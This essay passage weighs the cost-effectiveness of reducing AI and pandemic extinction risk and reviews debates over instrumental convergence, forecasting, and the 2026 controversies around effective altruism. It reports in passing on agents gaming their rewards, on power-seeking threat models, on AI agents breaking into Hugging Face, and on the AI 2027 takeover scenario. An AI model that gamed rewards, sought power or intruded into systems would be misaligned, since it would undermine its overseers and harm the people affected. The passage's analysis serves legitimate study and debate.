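The probability that a pandemic leads to an existential catastrophe matters just as much. Millett and Snyder-Beattie put it at 1 in 10,000, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary, though they think it is far too low. Raising it to 1 in 1,000 would triple the final result and put pandemic prevention ahead of bednets.

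There is even less evidence for the 1% cut. The World Bank estimated that spending $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year for five years would bring the world's health systems up to minimum international standards and prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie raised the cost to $250 billion to cover a century. They lowered the effect to 1% for existential risks, because anyone trying to kill everyone would design a disease to defeat medicine. That is a sensible reason to go below 20%, but it doesn't favour 1% over 0.1% or 5%. They knew of no quantitative assessment of how much US health security spending, almost $13 billion in 2017, had lowered the chance of any outbreak.

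With 10¹⁴ future lives, a cut of 1.4% would match bednets. Greaves and MacAskill also point out that $250 billion is at the top of the range of likely costs, and that a programme aimed specifically at extinction should do better than general improvements to health care. The calculation also leaves out ordinary pandemics, but including them would add little. If the century would otherwise bring one pandemic as deadly as the 1918 flu, which killed about 50 million people, preventing a fifth of that harm would add only 0.004 lives per $100.

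The pandemic estimate is therefore good evidence that the comparison is close if humanity stays on Earth for a million years, but weak evidence about which side wins. It offers little to people who discount the future. Millett and Snyder-Beattie find that, with a discount rate of 1% a year, their two lower estimates imply a cost of $110,000 to $9.7 million per year of life, and they concede that basic health care would then be a better purchase.

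### The AI estimate

For AI, Greaves and MacAskill start from surveys in which the median respondent put the risk of existential catastrophe at about 5%, and cut this to 0.1% to be cautious. They then estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of this risk, which lowers the total risk by 0.001 percentage points, or 1 in 100,000. If the future would contain 10¹⁴ lives, this saves an expected 100 lives per $100 spent.

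That is 4,000 times better than bednets. Even if $1 billion removed only 1/400,000 of a 0.1% risk, it would do as much good as bednets. The estimate therefore has far more room for error than the one for pandemics, but it has no equivalent of the World Bank's figures to support it. The 1% is a judgement about what good researchers and policy experts could achieve with the money, and nobody has derived it from the results of past projects.

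The judgement also dates from 2021, when donors gave far less to AI safety. If they funded the best projects first, the next billion will remove less than 1% of the risk.

If only the eight billion people now alive count, the same figures give 0.008 lives saved per $100, about a third of what bednets achieve. Most rationalists estimate a higher risk, which would change this result. They could defend their estimate by showing why AI systems would turn against people, or by asking forecasters with good records how likely that is.

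### Whether AI systems will seek power

Many arguments for a high risk rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that certain means are useful for almost any end. An AI system with the goal of curing cancer, winning at chess or making money will do better with more resources, and will fail if someone switches it off. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses this idea in a longer argument. He holds that by 2070 people will be able to build powerful AI agents and will have strong incentives to do so. He also holds that safe agents will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, and that some of the dangerous ones will seek power until humanity has permanently lost control.

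Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the usual defences of instrumental convergence establish much less than is needed to show that AI threatens humanity's existence. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The defences would have to show that a wide range of agents want power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it, not just that power would be useful to most agents.

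One defence is that training often produces the wrong goals. Developers rewarded one agent for leaving few tomatoes visibly dry, and it put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see any dry ones. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts such examples but thinks they show small errors in simple systems. When he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave the right moral reasons.

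The other defence is a 2021 mathematical proof by Alexander Turner and colleagues that, in a certain class of decision problems, keeping options open is usually the best policy. Suppose an agent can end up in one of three states, one of which is being switched off, and exactly one of the three is valuable to it. Any of the three could be the valuable one, and in two of those cases the agent should avoid being switched off. That share rises if staying on gives the agent more states to choose from.

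Thorstad makes two main objections to this theorem:

- **It can prove the opposite.** Replace the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep forever. This network now offers the most options, so by the same reasoning most agents should choose it. If they really would, there is an easy way to make AI safe. If they would see through the trick, counting states doesn't predict what agents do.
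- **Most possible values are not likely values.** There are many ways to harm an old lady and few ways to help her across the street. It doesn't follow that a decent person was lucky not to become a mugger, because upbringing doesn't pick values at random. Training doesn't either.

The second objection seems right, so the theorem tells us little about how real systems will behave. But a defender of Carlsmith can reply that Thorstad demands too much. Carlsmith's premise is that *some* misaligned systems will seek power on a dangerous scale. That could be true even if most capable systems never would, and one sufficiently powerful system might be enough. GPT-4o's refusal shows only that a model can give the right answer when asked. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were newer systems, and they did it despite whatever ability they had to tell right from wrong.

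Thorstad argues that the case for AI power-seeking is unproven, which is compatible with a risk of 0.1%. The AI estimate above already assumes 0.1%, so someone who lowered their view of the risk from 10% to that figure would have no reason to change the estimate. The drop matters much more if only people now alive count, because to match bednets, $1 billion would then have to remove a share of the risk 100 times as large as it would at 10%.

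### Forecasting tournaments

The largest attempt to settle the level of risk by forecasting was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, ran from June to October 2022. Some of the 169 participants were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or existential risk in general. The others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records on questions about the next year or two. They made forecasts alone and in teams, explained their reasons, and could earn money by persuading others.

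According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Few people changed their minds after months of discussion.

Participants offered mundane explanations, such as that the work took longer than they expected, notes were hasty, and teammates were often anonymous usernames in a comment thread. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. But a smaller study had the same result, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people who disagreed about AI to look for the questions that most divided them. The worried group put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%, and neither group moved much towards the other.

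About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, so as a group they were not independent of the movement whose priorities their forecasts might justify. The wording of questions may also affect forecasts. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. A member of the institute's staff expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters, who are more used to thinking about probabilities. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mocks such forecasting as making up a number, and the survey result partly supports his criticism.

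However, the superforecasters' low figures don't necessarily count against the cost-effectiveness estimates. Their median for extinction by engineered pathogens was 0.01%, which gives 0.04 lives per $100 in Greaves and MacAskill's calculation, better than bednets. The superforecasters' median for extinction by AI was 0.38%, nearly four times the figure Greaves and MacAskill assume.

### What the track record shows

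By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and that extending current trends was more accurate than the typical individual forecaster. Both groups underestimated AI. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July.

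The more accurate forecasters did not agree about extinction, and accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk. Correctly predicting next year's benchmark scores is little reason to trust someone's forecasts for the end of the century.

Later results on AI progress are mostly similar. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts from the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median predictions for 2025 were close on four of five benchmarks and well short only on the fifth, which tested cybersecurity.

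Superforecasters have since moved closer to experts on how much AI will change society by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares a panel's answers to the same question in 2025 and spring 2026. Both groups raised their estimates, superforecasters by about twice as much, and the two now nearly agree. This counts in favour of people who took fast progress seriously early on, but it is weaker evidence that they are right about extinction, since AI could transform the world without killing anyone.

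The newest forecasts explicitly connect catastrophe with speed. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts in May and June 2026 for the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. For *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the institute asked four leading AI models a similar question.

| Forecaster | Asked in | Chance of such an AI catastrophe by 2100 |
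|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster in the tournament | 2022 | 2% |
| Median expert in the tournament | 2022 | 12% |
| Median expert on the panel | 2026 | 5% |
| The same, if AI progress to 2030 is slow | 2026 | 2% |
| The same, if AI progress to 2030 is rapid | 2026 | 10% |
| Median of four AI models | 2026 | 12% |

The 2022 and 2026 forecasts came from different experts, so the fall from 12% to 5% doesn't show that experts have become less worried. A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity is also far less severe than extinction. Still, nearly all these forecasts are high enough to justify serious attention, but far below the 90% chance of extinction that MIRI's research leaders give.

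### Forecasting what safety work would do

A donor needs to know how much a project would lower the risk, which is harder to forecast than an ordinary question. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, such as how likely one event is if another happens, and they did significantly worse. Causal questions are harder still. For instance, governments may regulate AI heavily only when it is already dangerous, so regulation could go together with high risk even if it lowers that risk. Researchers are now testing causal forecasts on a computer strategy game because they can replay it with one decision changed, which they can't do with real history.

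The best available forecast of what safeguards would achieve is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, in which 46 experts estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also stopped users from getting round their models' restrictions and sellers of synthetic DNA screened their customers and orders.

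By this estimate, the safeguards remove about two-thirds of the risk, far more than the 1% in the extinction calculations. But the threshold for an epidemic is 100,000 deaths, so a cut of 0.85 percentage points saves as few as 850 lives a year in expectation. Saving that many lives through bednets would cost about $3.4 million. The safeguards may be worth far more than that because some epidemics would be much deadlier, but the forecast doesn't show how well they would work against an attacker who wanted to kill everyone.

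Evidence can at least narrow such disagreements. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, participants predicted the outcome of a randomised trial of how access to AI models affects people's laboratory skills. Superforecasters were more accurate than specialists in biosecurity and virology. Once participants had seen the trial's results and each other's forecasts, their estimates of the risk of an outbreak converged. In the tournament, they had argued for months without any experimental results. More trials like this one may be among the better uses of safety money, since the results would help donors decide how to spend the rest.

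### The community's own record

Rationalists and their allies have spent more than 20 years trying to lower the risk from AI, and their clearest success is that people in power now discuss the problem. Thorstad, who thinks the arguments don't justify the level of concern, lists nonprofits, university centres and government institutes in Britain and the United States that work on it. Britain's prime minister convened an international summit in 2023. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill aimed largely at existential risk, but the governor vetoed it. Prominent AI scientists such as Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also raised the alarm, so rationalists can't claim sole credit, but they were making the case long before it was respectable.

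AI safety work has also had practical results. METR, an evaluation group that grew out of an alignment research nonprofit, measures the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, and forecasters now rely on its figures. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped develop the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, which makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to assist with crimes. Governments and companies now have more information about the danger, and current systems behave better, but neither improvement is a measured reduction in the risk of extinction.

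The case against the community is that its warnings drew talent and money into building the technology it feared. Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, who became an early investor. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Former OpenAI employees who wanted more emphasis on safety founded Anthropic, with early money from Tallinn. Todd notes that by July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $100 billion, about 100 times what Coefficient Giving planned to allocate to catastrophic risks that year. Thorstad lists both companies among the organisations that devote significant resources to existential risk from AI.

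Some insiders share this worry. The people who ran Lightcone's offices in Berkeley, a hub for the community, closed them in 2023 partly because they suspected that the community's largest effect had been to speed AI up. Safety research is open to the same criticism. Training models on people's ratings made them safer to talk to, and also turned them into a product that hundreds of millions of people wanted. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method, has defended it, arguing that cruder techniques would have made the models useful anyway and that researchers need to solve easy alignment problems before hard ones.

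Defenders can similarly reply that someone would have built these systems without the companies, since computing power was getting cheaper and Google was already investing heavily in neural networks, and that it may be better to have some people in charge who worry about extinction. That is plausible, but a company founded to make AI safer can also push its rivals to move faster.

Even a small acceleration could matter a great deal. Suppose that safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, one of the rates in Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence. Launching five weeks earlier would then raise the risk by about 1% of its level, enough to cancel the benefit that Greaves and MacAskill expect from $1 billion of safety work. If the community hastened AI by a year, it would need more than $10 billion of equally effective work to offset the added risk. Likewise,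 a campaign that delayed AI by a few months could outweigh everything the community has spent.

No study measures the net effect of the community's work on the risk, because nobody knows who would have founded which companies if no one had written about friendly AI in the 2000s. Donors can still prefer projects that are unlikely to backfire. Screening orders for synthetic DNA does almost nothing to speed up AI, whereas research that makes models more obedient also makes them easier to sell. Such research therefore has to remove more risk to be worth the same money.

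## How the argument is received outside the community

People outside the rationalist community usually respond both to the expected-value argument and to the people who make it, some of whom finance or work for AI companies. Reactions to the argument can be evidence about its premises. AI researchers know more than most people about whether AI could escape human control, and philosophers test theories of value partly against ordinary moral judgements. But a donor's fraud conviction or an official's insults are not evidence about how likely extinction is or how much future lives matter.

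### Philosophers, economists and AI researchers

*Essays on Longtermism* has 30 chapters by supporters and critics. Greaves edited it with Jacob Barrett and Thorstad, one of the argument's most persistent opponents. Editors choose their contributors, so the book isn't evidence of how common either view is among philosophers. But people who have studied the argument for years still disagree, which is a reason to distrust anyone who finds it obviously right or silly.

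Economists have mostly treated the argument as a question about discounting, and the experts Drupp and colleagues surveyed disagreed widely about pure time preference.

Even economists who reject discounting may find the argument unconvincing. Cowen and Parfit had argued against discounting future lives, yet in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), Cowen quoted an attack by the psychologist and wrote that his own view was not far from it. Pinker accused parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities of moving from malaria prevention to "seeding the galaxy with supercomputers", and of adding one dubious assumption to another. The complaint about assumptions is fair, because their probabilities multiply. But when the stakes are this high, it takes a great many doubtful assumptions to make the expected value negligible.

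AI researchers are more worried. In 2023, their median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar outcome was 5% for most wordings of the question. This supports the premise that the risk is substantial, and so also the argument for reducing it to protect people now alive. It isn't evidence about the value of future lives, on which AI researchers have no special expertise.

### Do people find extinction uniquely bad?

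Parfit expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of humanity than between that war and extinction. Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested this in a series of studies with 2,507 people, reported in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order then said which difference was greater. Schubert and colleagues counted them as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the difference between the two catastrophes.

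Some participants saw only this plain version. Others read one of four variations:

- The catastrophe killed zebras instead of humans.
- It made people infertile instead of killing them.
- A short text pointed out that humanity could have a long future if it survived.
- Survival led to a very long future without war, crime or sadness.

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students |
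|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked |
| Infertility | 47% | 29% | Not asked |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | Not asked |
| Long and wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Parfit was right that most people see a greater difference between peace and a catastrophe that kills 99% of humanity than between that catastrophe and extinction. The study that tested this used 80% instead of 99%, which made his prediction harder to confirm, because the step to extinction then kills a fifth of humanity instead of a hundredth.

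Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long-term consequences. In both countries, the reminder doubled the share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad, which supports this conclusion. Some people therefore seem to disagree with Parfit because they aren't thinking about the future. But half of the British participants and three-fifths of the Americans still disagreed with him after the reminder. The large majorities in the last row depend on a guarantee that the future will be wonderful. Nobody can guarantee that, and *Better Futures* disputes it.

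In an earlier part of the research, 78% of 183 Americans said human extinction would be bad. But when asked whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, their average answer was 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to neutral. Under the total view in population ethics, the answer is clearly yes. People who leaned towards yes were more likely to find extinction bad, but the association was weak.

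People who work on reducing existential risk consistently found extinction uniquely bad, so they differ from the public in their moral judgements as well as their forecasts. Among the general public, participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were also more likely to agree with Parfit. That is slight evidence that people would hold his view on reflection, though being good at spotting trick questions doesn't necessarily make someone a better judge of ethics.

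### A priority, but not the highest

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States and China how likely extinction is this century and how likely it would have to be to become society's highest priority.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate of the risk this century | 5% | 15% |
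| Median risk at which prevention should come first | 30% | 40% |

A 5% risk of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths among people now alive. Yet when Americans ranked eight issues, reducing extinction risk came sixth on average, below health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and above only transport and car crashes. Someone maximising expected value would find this ranking hard to defend, even without counting future generations, unless they thought effort could barely reduce the risk. In another of the studies, about two-thirds of participants thought society could meaningfully reduce it.

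However, the answers depend heavily on the question. When Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction on its own, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority. The median participant wanted to spend 11% of the world's income on reducing the risk and believed the world was already spending 2%. In another study, participants compared extinction with five current issues, one at a time, and leaned slightly towards prioritising extinction risk. Citing the sixth-place ranking as the public's settled view would therefore be wrong.

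Two experiments tested whether people would change their priorities if they thought about the numbers differently. In one, half of the 1,000 American participants first considered a danger that would kill everyone in a city of a million. This lowered the median extinction risk that they thought would justify putting prevention first, from 20% to 9.5%, but had no detectable effect on how they ranked extinction against other issues.

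The other experiment, with 568 Americans, used 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value. The lesson taught people to multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do, and explained why an unlikely volcanic eruption might deserve expensive preparation. The training didn't change participants' priorities either. A short lesson is a weak test of a moral outlook, but the result counts against the idea that people give extinction a lower priority only because nobody has shown them the calculation.

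The participants did care about later generations. Their most strongly endorsed reasons for thinking extinction bad were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. A person can hold all three without thinking that 10²⁴ lives are a trillion times as important as 10¹². These attitudes are closer to Scheffler's and Knutzen's reasons for preserving humanity than to Bostrom's expected-value argument.

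### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Critics often respond that warnings about extinction distract people from the harm AI already does. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that people can worry about both and about the connections between them. The reply is logically right, but attention and money are limited, so it doesn't settle whether one concern displaces the other in practice.

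*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI systems as if they were human, describes a study in which Hoes and Gilardi showed people narratives about existential risk from AI. The narratives made participants more concerned about catastrophes but no less concerned about current harms. This is good evidence against the simplest form of the distraction claim, that people who start to fear extinction stop caring about bias or job losses.

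Institutions may behave differently. A regulator that assigns ten of its twenty staff to extinction risk has only ten left to work on discrimination, even if all twenty care about both. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. It treats the effects on funding and regulation as an open question. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), a position paper from a campaigning organisation, cites how resources are allocated as a sign that fear of superintelligence has affected priorities.

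*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the claim into steps and finds the causal links doubtful. In one version, talk of extinction feeds hype and investment, which distract from present harms. But ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear, and more investment wouldn't necessarily stop anyone from addressing current harms. The previous section's history of DeepMind and OpenAI suggests that warnings sometimes do encourage investment, though it offers little evidence about whether they displaced other concerns.

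Proof that publicising the argument distracts people from present problems would show that the publicity does harm, but it wouldn't show that the argument is wrong. If warnings about AI took funds away from work that saves lives today, donors should subtract the lives that work would have saved from the benefits of the warnings.

### Jacob Coxon's warning

In September 2026, the argument over extinction reached a much larger audience. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic, warned in a series of posts that people in the industry believed AI might kill everyone before the end of the decade. He accused OpenAI and Anthropic of gambling with people's lives. Yang (2026) reported on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn that the warning had more than 150 million views within days.

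Constantin (2026) reported in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that AI researchers backed the warning while the Pentagon rejected it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, called the warning a doom loop that expressed people's fear of data centres and of change. He thought markets, industry cooperation and contact with the government could reduce the dangers. His explanation of why people are afraid doesn't show that they are wrong, but critics can judge his proposed remedies on their merits.

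Coxon's warning was about the next few years and everyone alive at the time. It did not depend on any assumption about the size of the future, so people could share it without having heard of longtermism.

Others soon connected it with longtermism anyway. Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the 'Rationalists' and 'Longtermism'* noted that Coxon spent formative years in London's rationalist circles. The article calls the popular versions of effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism a mix of "absurd and nonsensical ideas". Its author is troubled that so many people who fear AI belong to these movements, but he insists that the absurdity of the ideas would not show that AI is safe.

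Both points are reasonable. If everyone who warned of extinction had got the idea from the same few blogs, ten warnings would be little more evidence than one. That is a reason to look for people who reached the same view independently, such as Hinton, and to examine the evidence about AI systems directly. Talking Points Memo is less accurate when it describes rationalists as very focused on extinction events that are often centuries or even millions of years away. Coxon was worried about this decade, and the median respondent to the LessWrong survey expected the singularity in 2040.

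### Pinker against Alexander

The best-known exchange of the autumn began on 20 September, when Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* because he considers such debates a spectator sport and a poor way to find the truth. He stood by his view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous", including the one in which an AI built to make paperclips uses human bodies as raw material.

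Pinker mainly argues that intelligence isn't a single quantity that one can extrapolate from mice to humans to superintelligence. He says any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that an AI would not be all-knowing however clever it was, because it could learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that he needs only the common-sense claim that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, and that later models will be more intelligent still. He accepts that progress will level off at some point, but sees no compelling reason for that to happen just below the human level. He also argued that abilities tend to improve together. The models best at translation are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, often without special training in each skill.

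Alexander then went through Pinker's earlier predictions. In 2022, critics had noticed that GPT-3 couldn't reliably add one trophy to two, and Pinker guessed that larger models would not overcome such failures, but GPT-4 did. In 2023 Pinker doubted that AI would improve exponentially. The record clearly favours Alexander on how capable AI would become. It is weaker evidence about extinction, because a system that surpasses people at nearly everything might have no wish to harm them, and the need for experiments, which Pinker had raised, could still limit how fast it gained power.

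Pinker answered at length in November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), which opens with *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander helped write. In the scenario, a superintelligence covers the land with factories and then kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Pinker notes that Alexander puts the probability of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three.

The essay covers altruism as well as intelligence, but Alexander and Pinker both start with whether AI will overtake people and destroy them. Alexander puts the chance of extinction at one in five, which means 1.6 billion expected deaths among people now alive, so he can make preventing it a priority without counting future generations. Those generations would matter far more to his case if Pinker persuaded him that the chance was one in 100,000.

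Alexander also accused Pinker of spreading claims that people fear AI because they are male or paranoid, or that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy. Pinker denied insulting anyone and said that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person. Alexander still called Pinker's public writing on AI dishonourable. This dispute may affect which readers are willing to consider the probability of extinction, although it doesn't change that probability.

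### FTX and the TESCREAL label

Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was effective altruism's most famous donor until the exchange collapsed in November 2022. A jury later convicted him of fraud. Scribner (2026) writes in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that the conviction damaged the movement's reputation.

The damage Bankman-Fried did to effective altruism's reputation has lasted. Futrelle's *What’s the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (The Nation, 2026) still uses him to illustrate the movement's excesses. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) reports an uproar when Manifund hired Caroline Ellison, who had run his trading firm and was also convicted of fraud.

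The affair has one real connection to the expected-value argument. In a 2022 interview, Cowen described a gamble with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything, and Bankman-Fried was willing to keep playing. Each round raises the expected value by 2%, so ten rounds raise it by about 22%, but the chance that anyone survives all ten is about 1 in 840. People who saw someone with this attitude managing other people's savings might reasonably become more suspicious of risk neutrality.

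Greaves and MacAskill's argument does not justify fraud, because it applies only to actions that violate no serious moral prohibition. A person can also bet their own money on a long shot without stealing anyone else's.

In 2023 Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym "TESCREAL" for a group of movements popular in Silicon Valley. *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026) lists them as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres, once a longtermist philosopher, had already written in *Current Affairs* describing the rationalists' outlook as a secular religion that serves the preferences of elites.

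Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* criticises the label but accepts that the concept can bring out the philosophy behind many of Silicon Valley's conversations. The concept is useful to a historian tracing the origins of Bostrom's hopes for digital minds, but less useful for judging a particular person or argument, because it encourages readers to attribute each movement's beliefs to all the others. Someone who wants to stop superintelligence altogether has little in common with someone who wants to merge with it, and fewer than half of respondents to the 2023 LessWrong survey thought the word "longtermist" fitted them well.

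### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

The US government stepped up its attacks on effective altruism in the same month as Coxon's warning. Futrelle reports that chip stocks fell after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke of the need to "pace" AI development. President Trump called fears of AI a hoax. Scribner reported for Axios that a Pentagon account on X then posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Mathur quotes another post, from 16 September, declaring that the United States would never be an effective altruist country.

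*Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes an effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy, and *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that Trump's allies wanted to make Amodei the face of "doomerism". The hostility was partly about a contract, because Anthropic had refused to give the military unrestricted use of its AI. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had responded earlier in the year with a jibe about "defective altruism".

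Officials also made the substantive objection that slowing down would let China take the lead. This objection concerns tractability, because a halt in one country might not lower the risk if it merely handed the most dangerous work to a less careful rival. MIRI wants a worldwide halt for this reason. One can doubt that governments would agree to it without doubting the danger or the value of future lives.

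The campaign against effective altruism doesn't seem to have reassured the public about AI. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The Fortune article presents the attacks on effective altruism as a way to discredit this wider anxiety before it leads to legislation. The poll is evidence that politicians can find support for regulating AI, but most respondents have no special knowledge of how likely extinction is.

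Peter Singer defended effective altruism in October in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (Singer, 2026). He cites The Economist for the claim that most people familiar with the movement's ideas support it. Those people may have looked into the movement because they already sympathised with it, so their support is a poor guide to what everyone else would think. Singer relies mainly on the lives that donors have saved through health charities, and on effective altruists' early warnings that AI might not obey people. He does not use the argument that a vast future makes survival overwhelmingly important.

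### Critics on the left and Anthropic's money

Left-wing critics make nearly the opposite complaint from the administration's. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified hoarding wealth. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, thinks the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and wants humanists to lead the opposition instead. Both sides can cite real examples, since effective altruists work for AI companies and also campaign to restrain them.

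Anthropic's plan to go public intensified this conflict. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) predicted in September that the listing would send billions of dollars to effective altruism, and described the company as basically an effective altruist organisation. Scribner more cautiously cites Time magazine's finding that Anthropic's early staff and funders had deep ties to effective altruism, but notes that neither Amodei nor his sister Daniela, the company's president, has identified as an effective altruist.

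Donations from Anthropic's shareholders could be very large. In August, Wallstreetcn carried a report that the company planned to list at a valuation of $2 trillion. At that valuation, each 1% of the company that shareholders gave away would be worth $20 billion, or 20 times what Coefficient Giving planned to allocate to catastrophic risks in 2026. How much they will give, and to which causes, is uncertain.

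Donors whose wealth is in Anthropic shares would lose money if governments stopped the development of superintelligence, so they have a financial reason to prefer technical safety research to a halt. Researchers who depend on their grants may hesitate to recommend a halt. This conflict of interest is a good reason to examine which projects the donors fund and to seek other funding, but it doesn't make survival less valuable.

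The new money would also bring diminishing returns, because after another $20 billion there would probably be fewer cheap ways left to lower the risk.
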